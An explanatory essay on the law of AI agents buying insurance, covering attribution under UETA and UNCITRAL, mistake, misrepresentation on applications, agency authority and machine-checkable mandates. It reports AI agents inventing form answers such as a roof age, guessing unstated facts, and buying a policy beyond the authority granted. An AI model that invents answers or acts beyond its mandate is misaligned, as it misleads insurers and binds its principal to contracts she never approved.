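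Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. A lack of human review therefore doesn't by itself prevent a contract, but ordinary law still governs the terms, so the section doesn't make an unfair or illegal term enforceable.

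The definition of an electronic agent in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) covers any program used to act without a person's review, which describes a language model with a `bind_policy` tool well enough. The act's 1999 comments assume that electronic agents follow preset programming, but they also discuss future programs that learn and write their own instructions, and say courts may read the definition to take account of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also treats UETA as applying to AI agents that make purchases.

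UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute an automated action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution.

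The guide identifies the user by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. If the homeowner buys a policy through an app in ChatGPT, the purchase is attributed to her because she set the task and the policy covers her house, even though OpenAI runs the model. The prices that the insurer's tools return are attributed to the insurer. UNCITRAL stresses that attribution only identifies the person behind the output. Other rules determine who ultimately pays.

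### When a mistaken contract can be undone

UETA has a rule for errors people make when dealing with automated systems. Suppose the homeowner deals directly with an insurer's automated sales agent, types a deductible of $5,000 when she means $500, and the system binds the policy at once. Section 10(2) lets her avoid the effect of the error if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the insurer that she didn't intend to be bound and follow its reasonable instructions for returning whatever she received. She must not have benefited from what she received. The insurer can't remove this right in its terms, but the right doesn't apply if a confirmation screen lets her catch the error.

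The ban on benefit is awkward for insurance because three weeks of cover are arguably a benefit even if no loss occurred, and the homeowner can't return them. She is safest if she finds the error before the policy starts.

Whether section 10(2) helps her is much less clear when her own AI agent makes the error. The best argument for her is that section 9 treats the agent's acts as hers, so its errors should be hers too. She is also still an individual dealing with an insurer's machine, which is the situation the rule was meant for. But the text requires an error "made by the individual", and section 9 attributes records and signatures, not mistakes. In its comment, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws limits the rule to human error and classes an electronic agent's error as a "system error". The rule is also meant to make anyone who acts through a machine build in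 safeguards, and here both sides act through one. A court would probably refuse her the special right under section 10(2).

If her software had answered the insurer's confirmation form without showing it to her, the insurer could also argue that the form offered a chance to correct the error and that her software failed to use it.

A different part of section 10 applies if the two sides have agreed on a check for errors. If the homeowner's software skips a check that would have caught the error, an insurer that did its own part of the check can escape the erroneous record, but the homeowner can't. Outside these rules, the ordinary law of mistake applies. In most of the United States, a party can escape a contract over its own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for that party, and wasn't a risk it bore. The party must also show either that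 enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, has a similar effect for all automated systems. One party can't rely on the other's automated action if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that it wasn't expected. The homeowner would have to prove both conditions, and the insurer's knowledge is usually harder to prove.

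### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The dispute in *Quoine* was over thirteen cryptocurrency trades that software made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore and also supplied most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which stopped receiving outside prices, and the offers on the exchange thinned out. The exchange's software then flagged two customers' loans as at risk of default and bought ether for them at the best available price. The seller, B2C2, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case the market was empty. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

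B2C2 sued and won on the contract claim. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 should have known it. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal found no mistake about a term of the contract. Both programs had worked as designed, and the customers' error was to assume that the exchange wouldn't fail. In case it was wrong about this, the majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Because the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, it looked at what the programmer knew from writing the program up to when the contract was made. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price, and whether he was acting to exploit this. He had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 from surprises, so the trades stood. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have given more weight to what a reasonable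 trader would have concluded on seeing the trades.

In a simpler mistake, an insurer's server could put dollars in the premium field of the `bind_policy` tool, which takes cents. It would then offer a year's home cover for $21 instead of $2,100, and the assistant could accept while the homeowner is asleep. This mistake does concern a term of the contract, but it is unclear how *Quoine* applies to the question of knowledge, because no programmer decided how a language model should respond to a $21 quote. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* identifies this gap and asks whose mental state a court should examine. The court could examine the developer's or the homeowner's. It might also look at the assistant's log, especially if the model had written that the price looked wrong and then bought the policy anyway.

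The "reason to know" test in American law and article 8 is better suited to purchases made through an AI agent than a test of actual human knowledge, which would let buyers keep the benefit of every pricing error as long as nobody was watching the agent. Any reasonable person would realise that no insurer means to cover a house for $21 a year, whether or not the buyer's agent detected the error.

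### The assistant accepts a $5,000 deductible

The homeowner set a limit of $1,000, but her assistant binds a $2,100 policy with a $5,000 deductible. The act is attributable to her under UETA and the Model Law, even if the result surprises her. Whether she can claim that the assistant exceeded its authority is a separate question. The doctrine of mistake probably won't help her, because many people choose a $5,000 deductible to save on the premium, and the insurer never saw her instruction.

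Her position is worse after a loss. If a burst pipe causes $12,000 of damage, the insurer pays $7,000 instead of the $11,000 that the policy she asked for would have paid. Undoing the contract would cost her the $7,000 as well, so she needs a court to rewrite the deductible, a remedy called reformation. Courts grant it when the document doesn't match what both sides agreed, or when one side knew of the other's mistake and kept quiet, but neither is true here.

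The result could have been different if the assistant had sent `max_deductible: 1000` with the quote request and the insurer's system had bound $5,000 anyway, because the insurer would have had reason to know that the deductible exceeded the customer's limit. Personal agents should therefore send such limits. They should keep the price ceiling private, because an insurer that knows the customer will pay $2,400 has less reason to offer $2,100.

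### Two AI agents agree on a term nobody read

Now the homeowner's assistant negotiates with the insurer's sales agent, which offers $60 off if she shuts off the water whenever the house is empty for more than three days. The assistant accepts because the price, $2,040, is within her limits. Section 14 clearly allows this contract. The law of mistake gives her little help, because someone who goes ahead knowing she hasn't seen the terms usually bears the risk of what they contain.

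She would have to attack the term itself, for example as unconscionable or as wording the insurer had no permission to use. If "empty" is unclear, courts would generally read it against the insurer, because the insurer wrote the policy. The insurer might reply that her assistant helped write this sentence. This argument seems weak against someone who never saw the sentence, but it has some force against a company that negotiates through its own AI agent. An insurer can avoid the dispute by letting its sales agent choose only from terms a person has already approved.

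### The insurer's AI agent promises excluded cover

In the third case, the insurer's sales agent tells the assistant that the $2,100 policy includes water backup. The policy form excludes it, and nobody has added an endorsement to cover it. When the basement floods, the insurer can't avoid responsibility for the message by attributing it to the chatbot. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected it in 2024 and awarded him damages.

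Attributing the chat model's statements to the insurer doesn't settle what the policy covers. If the flood happens while only a binder is in force, the homeowner can argue that water backup was one of its terms. Once the insurer has issued the policy, it will rely on the written exclusion, and most American courts won't let an insurer's earlier statements create cover that the policy excludes. She could seek reformation of the policy on the ground that both sides had agreed to include water backup. The insurer would answer that its pricing engine had quoted a policy without that cover, and that only the chat model's messages had included it. She could also claim damages for misrepresentation without having to show that the policy covers the flood.

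Article 8 wouldn't help the insurer. Even if the insurer couldn't have expected the message, the homeowner had no reason to doubt it, because insurers commonly sell water-backup cover. A promise to replace anything in the house that ever breaks would have given the homeowner reason for doubt.

### Proposals for new rules

The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* makes the case that existing law is not enough. It summarises an April 2026 paper by Bridget McCormack, the association's president, and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that ordinary market development won't supply the missing legal infrastructure, and that courts and regulators will instead apply doctrines that weren't designed for autonomous AI agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. They want the companies building these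 systems, and the institutions that support them, to shape the rules before disputes arise. The association sells dispute resolution, so it has an interest in how these rules develop.

Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* starts from the opposite working hypothesis, that UETA, E-SIGN and similar laws can "easily be leveraged" to meet many of the main challenges. Stanford's position is stronger on whether a contract exists and whose act it was, but the arbitration association's is stronger on mistake. The $21 policy and the $5,000 deductible depend on what someone knew, and the statutes provide little guidance on whose knowledge to examine.

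Contracts can fill some of the gap. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that companies could put in a framework agreement or a platform's rules. The text is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, and the European Law Institute (ELI) hasn't approved it. It covers only dealings between businesses, so it would not apply to the homeowner. For consumers, the ELI adopted separate model rules on AI assistants in April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025).

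The draft makes each party bear the legal effects of its own system's actions, but offers ways to exclude "unexpected outcomes". It gives three alternative definitions of that term, and the choice among them can decide a case, such as one in which a restaurant sets a $1,000 limit and its AI agent accepts a $5,000 deductible.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | Does the $5,000 deductible qualify? |
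|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract | Only if the framework agreement contains the $1,000 limit |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Doubtful, since businesses often accept deductibles of this size |
| Departs from parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | Probably, even if the insurer never saw the limit |

The last definition protects the restaurant best but makes the insurer bear the risk of a setting it can't see.

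The draft's options also differ in what a party must do after an unexpected outcome. One releases the party without requiring notice. This would be a bad rule for insurance, because the restaurant could say nothing, then claim if its kitchen burned or reject the policy if the year passed without a loss. Another keeps the party bound unless it objects promptly. That is fairer to the insurer, but only works if someone at the restaurant reads the policy soon after the AI agent buys it.

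## Who answers for the statements in an application

Insurance customers must disclose more of what they know than parties to most commercial deals, because the price and the cover depend on facts that the customer usually knows best. Davey (2025), in *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century*, traces the English rule to the eighteenth century and to a view of the insurer as the vulnerable side. The usual justification is that disclosure saves insurers from investigating every risk themselves. Davey thinks this partly reverses cause and effect, since insurers may be able to sell quickly only because the law puts the duty on the customer.

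An AI agent that fills in an insurance application takes over the customer's job of answering the insurer's questions. A wrong answer, unlike a wrong deductible, may not appear in the policy.

### The wrong roof age

The application requires the age of the Massachusetts homeowner's roof, which she has never told her assistant. The assistant finds the listing from when she bought the house in 2016, sees the words "new roof" and enters ten years. Those words referred to the porch roof. The main roof is 25 years old, as an inspection report in her email would have shown.

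The insurer binds the policy for $2,100. If the application had given the roof's correct age, the insurer would have charged $2,800, which is above her $2,400 limit. In March a storm tears open the roof and rain ruins two bedrooms. The damage comes to $41,000, so she claims $40,000 after her $1,000 deductible. The insurer's adjuster inspects the roof and sees that it is much older than ten years.

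### Massachusetts: the whole policy can fall

A misrepresentation is a false statement made while negotiating the policy. If it is material (serious enough to count in law), the insurer can rescind the policy, which undoes the contract from the start. The insurer then pays no claims and normally refunds the premium.

Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 186*, a misstatement defeats a policy only if someone made it "with actual intent to deceive" or if the matter misstated "increased the risk of loss". The section covers statements made by the insured "or in his behalf", so the homeowner can't defend herself by pointing out that her assistant typed the answer. Nobody meant to deceive the insurer, so the misstatement defeats her policy only if the matter misstated increased the risk of loss.

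Those words can apply even when the actual risk hasn't grown. In *Barnstable County Insurance v. Gale* (Lynch, 1997), a man renewed a personal liability policy without mentioning a second car, which would have added $30 to his premium. He never had both cars on the road at once, and the state's highest court accepted that the actual risk hadn't increased. It still let the insurer void the policy because a true answer would have raised the premium. The roof would have raised the homeowner's premium by $700, so her insurer can probably refund her $2,100 and pay nothing.

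The claim needn't have anything to do with the roof. In *Guerrier v. Commerce Insurance* (Brown, 2006), a dispute over a stolen car, the state's Appeals Court said that "risk of loss" isn't limited to the kind of loss that occurred. A kitchen fire would therefore leave the homeowner in the same position. Other states' rules can be more favourable to the homeowner. Cozen O'Connor's *State by state rescission standards select jurisdictions* describes an Arkansas defence that requires the insurer to show a causal link between the misstatement and the loss.

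The homeowner's best defense in Massachusetts is that the insurer's question was ambiguous. In *Schultz v. Tilley* (Blake, 2017), a home insurer had asked about a dog's "bite history", and the application recorded no biting incidents, although the bulldog had bitten two other dogs. The Appeals Court held that the question could reasonably be read as covering only bites on people, and that an honest answer to one reasonable reading isn't a misrepresentation. If the homeowner's insurer had asked for the year of the last roof update, as Mylo's estimate tool does, 2016 would arguably have been true because of the porch. The homeowner couldn't make that argument if the question was about the age of the main roof.

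### The UK consumer rules

British consumers once had to volunteer everything a "prudent insurer" would consider relevant. The Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law* project recommended that insurers instead ask for what they want to know. Parliament agreed, and the *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012* now requires the consumer only to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation. The insurer has a remedy if the consumer failed to take that care and the insurer can show that, without the misrepresentation, it would have refused the contract or offered different terms.

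If the same house were in Britain, a court would compare the homeowner with a reasonable consumer, considering how clear the question was, what the insurer's publicity said and whether an agent was acting for her. The Act doesn't say whether software can be such an agent. She could argue that an insurer that advertises to personal agents has invited customers to buy through them. The insurer would reply that inviting assistants to apply didn't give them permission to guess, and that a reasonable person checks the answers first. The insurer's argument seems stronger the clearer the question was and the easier it was for her to check the answers.

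The remedy depends on whether the misrepresentation was careless or "deliberate or reckless". It was deliberate or reckless if the consumer knew that it was untrue or misleading, or didn't care whether it was, and also knew that the matter was relevant to the insurer, or didn't care whether it was. The insurer must prove this, although the Act presumes that a consumer knows a matter is relevant if the insurer asked a clear and specific question about it.

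The Act's test is the consumer's state of mind, even if the assistant's log contains an entry that would look reckless had a person written it, such as "roof age not found, using 10". The Act specifies when someone else's state of mind counts, as with the person whose life a policy insures, but has no such rule for software. It also leaves the general law of agency unchanged, so the point is not settled. A homeowner who never saw the question about roof age is more naturally described as careless, though that description would be harder to defend if she had told the assistant to enter whatever got the best price.

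For a careless misrepresentation, the insurer's remedy follows what it would have done with the true answer. If it would have charged more, it pays this share of the claim:

$$\frac{\text{premium charged}}{\text{premium it would have charged}} = \frac{2{,}100}{2{,}800} = 75\%$$

The insurer might also have excluded the old roof itself. Suppose $16,000 of the $41,000 in damage is to the roof and $25,000 is to the bedrooms.

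| The insurer's position | Payment on the claim | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answer; it would have charged $2,800 | $30,000 | Keeps $2,100 |
| Careless answer; same price, but no cover for the roof | $24,000 | Keeps $2,100 |
| Careless answer; $2,800 and no cover for the roof | $18,000 | Keeps $2,100 |
| Careless answer; it would have refused the house | Nothing | Returns $2,100 |
| Deliberate or reckless answer | Nothing | May keep $2,100, unless that would be unfair |

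She can't object that she would never have paid $2,800, because the calculation depends on what the insurer would have done. Under the first row, she is still $30,000 better off than she would be in Massachusetts, not counting the refund. The driver with the second car would have gained even more from this rule. If his premium at renewal was still the original $110, a British insurer would have paid about 79% of his claim.

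If the error is found before any loss, the insurer can apply the same reduction or changed terms to future claims, after giving her notice. Either side can then end the policy on reasonable notice, with a refund for the unused part. It is therefore still worth checking the answers after the assistant has bought the policy.

### What a business knows through its agents

Suppose the same roof is on a British restaurant owned by a company whose AI agent buys its insurance. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, the company must make a "fair presentation of the risk". It has to volunteer every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it should ask more. The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible. As Davey explains, the reformers worried about customers handing over huge unfiltered datasets, which an AI agent could easily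 do.

A company has no mind of its own, so the law treats what certain people know as what the company knows. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, these people are the company's senior management and the individuals responsible for its insurance. According to the Act's official notes, the second group would include a risk manager and may include an individual acting as broker. The Act excludes confidential information that a broker learned through work for an unconnected client.

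An AI agent isn't an "individual", so the company doesn't automatically know everything its agent has read. But it ought to know whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed, including information that others hold. If an inspection report is in a mailbox the AI agent can search, a court would probably expect the agent to find it. Software may also raise the standard for a reasonable search, because a search that once took an employee a week can now take minutes.

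The answer "ten years" breaches the duty for a simpler reason. It is a statement of fact, and a material statement of fact must be substantially correct, whatever the company knew, whereas a statement of belief need only be made in good faith. "A 2016 listing mentions a new roof, but we haven't confirmed its age" is probably acceptable, because it is honest and gives the insurer enough to know what to ask about.

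The remedies broadly follow the consumer scheme, including the 75% payment. Weightmans' *Insurance Act remedies for a breach of the duty of fair presentation* notes that the insurer must establish the premium it would have charged, which may expose its pricing models to challenge. Browne Jacobson's *Duty of fair presentation* reports, however, that the Court of Appeal in *Delos v Allianz* rejected the argument that a policyholder can escape the consequences by showing that it would have complied with any terms the insurer would have imposed. If the insurer would have required a roof survey, the restaurant can't escape the consequences by showing that it would have arranged one.

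The Act's test for what an insurer knows also assumes that people decide whether to accept the risk. An insurer knows what is known to the individuals who take part in that decision, and it ought to know information it holds that is readily available to them. When software accepts a restaurant's application by itself, it is hard to say who those individuals are. A court might decide that they are the underwriters who wrote the software's rules. Otherwise, an insurer with a photograph of the old roof in its files could claim to know nothing about it.

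### When the insurer's side makes the mistake

Suppose the insurer's form arrives with the roof field prefilled as "2016" from a data supplier, and the assistant sends it back unchanged. The homeowner can say that the insurer relied on its own data and not on her. *Guerrier* gives her some support. Marie Guerrier signed blank forms at an office that sold policies for the insurer, and the office recorded her date of birth as the date she first got a driving licence in Haiti. The insurer noticed, changed the licence date to her seventeenth birthday and asked no questions. After a theft, it tried to void the policy, but the Appeals Court ruled for her.

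That decision depended on the customer having given truthful information to the insurer's agent. A homeowner whose assistant returned a wrong figure has a weaker case, particularly if the form asked her to check it. In Britain, failing to confirm or amend earlier details when an insurer asks can count as a misrepresentation. But if the insurer's software fills in a customer's insurance history without showing it on the form, as Guidewire's example configuration appears to do, it is hard to see how the customer has stated anything.

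In another version, the assistant shows the homeowner "Roof: 10 years" and she presses confirm. Her confirmation changes little in Massachusetts, where the answer already counted as hers, but it makes it harder to blame anyone else. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut did not excuse a customer who signed a two-page form after reading only part of it, because the law there expects applicants to use "reasonable diligence" to see that their answers are correctly written. In Britain, confirming could make her position worse. If she reads the screen, remembers the inspector warning her about an old roof and confirms anyway, the insurer can argue that she was reckless.

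A confirmation that an AI agent sends by itself may not count as the applicant's. Agency Checklists describes a Massachusetts dispute in which an insurer argued that cover depended on the applicant's own signature on the renewal form. An insurer could similarly argue that cover depends on the applicant personally pressing the confirmation button.

The homeowner's position is much better if her assistant gives the right age but the insurer's sales agent mishears "25" and records "5". Under *Guerrier*, an insurer can't void a policy because its own agent wrote down a true answer wrongly, even if the customer never read the form. There is no good reason to treat a language model more leniently than a clerk. The British consumer Act similarly treats an agent as the insurer's if the insurer expressly authorised it to collect the information. The homeowner would still need a record of what her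 assistant said, and her case would be much harder if the sales agent read back "five years" and her assistant agreed.

The British Act lists factors that a court could use in unclear cases, such as apps inside ChatGPT. Giving impartial advice, providing a fair analysis of the market and charging the customer a fee suggest that an agent acts for the customer. Selling for only one insurer, or using its name, suggests that the agent acts for the insurer. By these factors, an app carrying one insurer's brand looks like the insurer's agent, and a subscription assistant that compares the market looks like the customer's.

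### What AI agents do with missing facts

As of December 2026, no reported court decision appears to address an application completed by a customer's AI agent, and no regulator appears to have said who answers for one. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) addresses businesses that use AI agents for work such as handling queries and recommending products, so it is more relevant to the insurer's sales agent than to the homeowner's assistant. No one seems to have published an experiment on AI agents completing real insurance applications.

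The closest experiment, *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), is about forms in general. It gave 13 models questions that the input couldn't answer, such as how people had replied to a post when no replies were visible. When asked in ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 declined to describe the replies in 98% of trials. When a form required an answer, it invented one in all 40 trials. Adding an explicit "insufficient evidence" option stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers, but the nine open-weight models still did so in 60% to 100% of trials. Telling the model not to infer an answer made no difference for four of the six models tested with a required field.

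Whether a model invented an answer also depended on the kind of field. In a second test, on customer calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 always invented a mood when it had to pick one from a list, but never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available". Three Claude models refused to invent either. Newer models have since replaced these, and the test wasn't about insurance, but a menu of roof ages without "unknown" also gives an agent no way to record that it doesn't know.

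Other evidence shows AI agents searching or guessing when they could ask. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed or blurred parts of 48 computer tasks. When the missing part was context, such as which data source to use, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than with full instructions, but didn't succeed more often. The researchers suggest that some of the increase came from searching through possible sources. How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company, and the agent added Apple.

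In Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, lawyers told a chatbot that they worked from home in Austin and generally stayed within ten miles. It advised them to enter "realistic mileage" of about 5,000 to 6,000 miles a year, a figure they had never given, and offered to help with the quote form. The lawyers call their test unscientific, but a driver could easily copy that number into an application.

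### Giving every answer a source

An assistant should store each answer with its source, and ordinary code should refuse to send an answer without one, because Usman's results suggest that instructing the model isn't enough. The code should also check that the cited document exists and contains the fact, since a model can invent a source for a made-up fact, such as the age of a roof.

| Source of the answer | Example | What the assistant should do |
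|---|---|---|
| The customer | She says the roof dates from 2001 | Use it and keep her words |
| A document about the house | The inspection report | Use it and name the document |
| An inference | "New roof" in a listing | Ask her before using it |
| The insurer | "2016" already in the form | Check it, and record that the insurer supplied it |
| None | No record found | Ask her, or answer "unknown" |

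In the design in *System 1 agents* (2026), if a required input is missing or uncertain, the user sees a fixed prompt rather than wording chosen by the model. The prompt contains the input's name and the first 120 characters of its description, so an insurer that wants a reliable answer should put the question at the start of that description. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) places similar constraints on an insurer's underwriting assistant, which must cite a source for each risk factor and flag missing information for a person. A second model checks every stated fact against the submission.

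Asking applicants fewer questions can make risk assessment less accurate. Silva, Teixeira and Lima (2026), in *AI in Insurance*, tested life insurance questionnaires that a language model adapted to each applicant. Users preferred them and answered fewer questions, but the traditional forms assessed risk slightly more accurately. IA Magazine's *To Err Is Human* argues that looking facts up can help because software can search more sources than a busy human insurance agent. The homeowner's assistant would have got the roof right if it had searched her email as well as the old listing.

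Before binding the policy, the assistant should show her the answers that affect the price or whether the insurer will accept the house. The insurer knows which answers these are and can mark them in its tool's schema. She is more likely to catch the error if she sees "Roof: 10 years, guessed from the 2016 listing" than if she sees "Roof: 10 years" in a list of forty answers.

Honest answers can make an assistant look worse. If the homeowner's assistant had given the true roof age, it would have reported that this insurer's price was over her limit, while one that guessed would have found her a policy for $2,100. Anyone who compares assistants only by the prices they find will favor the one that guessed. An insurer can reduce the problem by accepting "unknown" as an answer when it quotes, then checking the facts before it binds the policy. Kin already asks customers to inspect their own homes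 at that stage, and a photograph might have been enough to establish this roof's age.

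## What authority an agent has, and how it is limited and proved

An AI agent can correctly fill in an application for an insurance policy that nobody told it to buy. Whether the customer must pay for that policy depends largely on the agent's authority. This is easy to confuse with the agent's identity or its access.

| Notion | What it settles | In the homeowner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which AI agent is making the request | The assistant registered to her account |
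| Access | What its token lets it reach | Every tool that her own login can use |
| Legal authority | What the principal has allowed it to do | Renew or replace the home policy, within her limits |
| Apparent authority | What the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead the other side to believe | Depends on what she agreed to when she connected the assistant |

Legal authority, which lawyers usually call actual authority, can be express or implied. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that implied authority includes whatever is reasonably incidental to an express instruction. An instruction to replace a policy probably implies authority to cancel the old one, but only once the new one is in force. It is much less clear that the instruction lets the assistant promise that the homeowner will shut off her water whenever she is away, because that promise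 changes how she has to run her house.

### Full access without authority

Suppose the homeowner connected her assistant to her insurer's system in October, only to fetch a copy of her policy for her mortgage lender. The token the insurer issued also lets the assistant call `bind_policy` and `cancel_policy`. In December, before she has mentioned renewal, the assistant finds a better price and buys a $2,100 policy. The insurer knows which AI agent made the request, and the token was valid, but she had authorised the assistant only to fetch a document. FBT Gibbons likewise says of linked accounts in general that proof a transaction was made through an account isn't proof that the owner intended it.

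The insurer would argue that the assistant had apparent authority. Such authority has to come from the homeowner's own words or conduct, so the assistant can't create it by announcing that it has permission. The insurer has a good case if she agreed to a screen that read "HomeAssistant may buy and cancel policies for you", but a weak one if the screen only read "Connect your account". An insurer that wants to rely on its tokens should issue separate ones for reading documents and for buying policies, and describe each in plain words.

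This reasoning borrows from the law on human agents. UETA, the state law on electronic transactions, instead treats software as the customer's tool and its acts as her own. On a strict reading, someone who starts a program is responsible for whatever it does, even without authority. The homeowner would argue that the statute covers only "the act of the person", and that a purchase she never asked for doesn't become hers because the software used her token. Her argument seems stronger when she gave access for a quite different purpose, but courts have had few chances to decide the question.

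The $5,000 deductible is an easier case because she did tell her assistant to buy a policy, and the insurer couldn't see her $1,000 limit. A principal generally can't rely on a secret limit against someone who reasonably believed the agent had the usual powers, so she is probably bound on either approach.

She can also ratify an unauthorised purchase, which means adopting it afterwards. Keeping the policy once she knows its terms would usually be enough. If she doesn't ratify it and isn't otherwise bound, the insurer is worse off than it would be with a human agent. A person who claims authority they don't have must normally compensate the other side, but the insurer can't sue software, so it would have to look for a claim against the company that made or ran the agent.

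### How insurers already delegate the power to bind

Insurers have long let other firms commit them to risks within limits. At Lloyd's of London, a market of many separate insurers, an insurer can let an outside firm, called a coverholder, accept risks under a binding authority agreement. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite there, publishes templates for these agreements. The templates' usual terms translate fairly directly into a mandate for an AI agent, a recorded statement of what it may do, within what limits and until when.

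| Usual term in a binding authority agreement | Equivalent in an AI agent's mandate |
|---|---|
| The people who may bind cover | The AI agent that may act |
| Classes of insurance | Kinds of policy and permitted acts |
| Territories | The property to be insured |
| The most the coverholder may insure on one risk | The highest premium for one policy |
| Total premium the coverholder may accept in the period | Total spending |
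| Referral of risks outside these terms | A question to the principal |
| Regular lists of policies, premiums and claims | A report of each act |
| Audits of the coverholder's files | Access to the AI agent's log |
| An end date and a right to cancel | Expiry and revocation |

Some coverholders set prices within guidelines, some must use fixed rates, and others must send every risk to the insurer before binding it. ACORD's workflow similarly requires a human underwriter to authorise binding.

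These agreements matter most for an insurer's own sales agent, or for a coverholder that wants to use one. A coverholder should get the insurer's consent before it lets an AI agent bind policies, because the agreement names the people who may bind them and usually restricts delegating that power.

Lloyd's controls on coverholders are an incomplete model for a personal AI agent. Lloyd's vets coverholders, and an insurer can sue one that exceeds its authority. Audits take place only after the coverholder has acted. If a coverholder insures a house outside its territory, the customer may well still be covered, because they had no reason to know about the limit. The insurer then has to recover its loss from the coverholder. An AI agent has no assets to pay such a claim, so its limits need to stop an unauthorised contract before the agent makes it.

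### A mandate that a computer can check

A basic mandate can be written as a rule that allows a purchase only if every condition holds:

$$\text{allow} = S \land (t_0 \le t \le t_1) \land (a \in P) \land (p \le L) \land (u + p \le T) \land \neg R$$

Here $S$ means that the principal's signature is valid for this exact mandate. The current time is $t$, and the mandate runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$. The requested act $a$ must be in the permitted list $P$. The premium $p$ can't exceed the per-policy limit $L$, and $p$ plus the amount already committed, $u$, can't exceed the total limit $T$. $R$ means that the principal has revoked the mandate.

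The homeowner's mandate might run from 1 December to 31 January, permit renewing and binding, and set both limits at $2,400. The $2,100 policy would pass even with a $5,000 deductible, because the rule covers only the price. She also needs conditions that cap the deductible at $1,000, require water-backup cover and keep the rebuilding limit at least as high as it is now. If the mandate also permits cancelling, it should forbid the assistant to cancel the old policy until the new one is in force. An instruction like "Get me decent cover" can't go into the rule until she or her assistant has turned it into specific terms like these.

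Ordinary code should run the check, since a language model can misread its limits or be prompted to ignore them. It is less clear who should run that code. A check on the insurer's server would catch faults in the assistant's software, but it would also reveal the $2,400 ceiling, which the homeowner is better off keeping private. A separate service could hold the mandate and tell the insurer only whether a given amount is allowed. The insurer could still find the ceiling by asking about $2,200, then $2,300, and so on until the answer was no, so the service should restrict repeated questions.

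A service must check whether a mandate has been revoked each time an agent uses it, because the signature stays valid after the customer cancels. If the service relies on an hour-old list of revoked mandates, an agent can still buy a policy at 2:40 under a mandate the customer cancelled at 2:00.

### Two purchases against one limit

Now the homeowner adds her car insurance to the mandate and raises the total limit to $3,000. One AI agent finds home cover for $2,200, another finds car cover for $1,400, and each tries to buy its policy at the same moment.

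| Order of events | Total committed |
|---|---|
| The home agent reads the total and finds room for $2,200 | $0 |
| The car agent reads the total and finds room for $1,400 | $0 |
| The home agent commits $2,200 | $2,200 |
| The car agent commits $1,400 | $3,600 |

Each purchase passes its own check, but together they exceed the limit by $600. Better models wouldn't prevent this, because both agents apply the rule correctly to a total that is about to change.

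Atomic reservation fixes this. A single ledger checks the total and sets the money aside in one indivisible step, so no other request can come in between. If the home agent's request arrives first, the ledger reserves $2,200, which leaves $800, and refuses the car agent's request for $1,400. If the car agent's request arrives first, the ledger has $1,600 left and refuses the home policy. The limit holds either way, but the order of arrival determines whether the house or the car goes without a policy. If the homeowner cares more about the house, she should set money aside for it before either agent starts.

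Two insurers can't run this check separately, since each sees only one of the purchases. The ledger has to sit somewhere that both requests pass through, such as the homeowner's software, her bank or a mandate service. It must also keep a reservation after a timeout until the outcome of the purchase is confirmed. If it released the $2,200 while the home insurer was still processing the request, the car agent could spend the money just before the home policy took effect. Keeping the reservation may tie up her budget for hours, but that is usually a smaller problem than overspending.

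### Provable Authority

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that combines these checks. Its authors are all executives of ChainIT, whose platform the protocol is built on. The protocol is designed for payments by people as well as by AI agents. It is meant to address the problem that a bank or seller can verify a signature but generally can't verify that the signer still has authority for the exact transaction.

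An organisation first records who may do what, and within which limits. Someone on that record can give a registered AI agent a narrower authority. When the agent proposes a transaction, the system computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of the transaction's listed details change. The system applies fixed rules to check the authority, the supporting evidence and whether anyone has revoked the grant. A ledger reserves the money, and the system issues a credential that works once, for that digest only. Before paying, the payment system recomputes the digest from the instruction it received. The agent never gets unrestricted access to the account or the final power to execute a payment.

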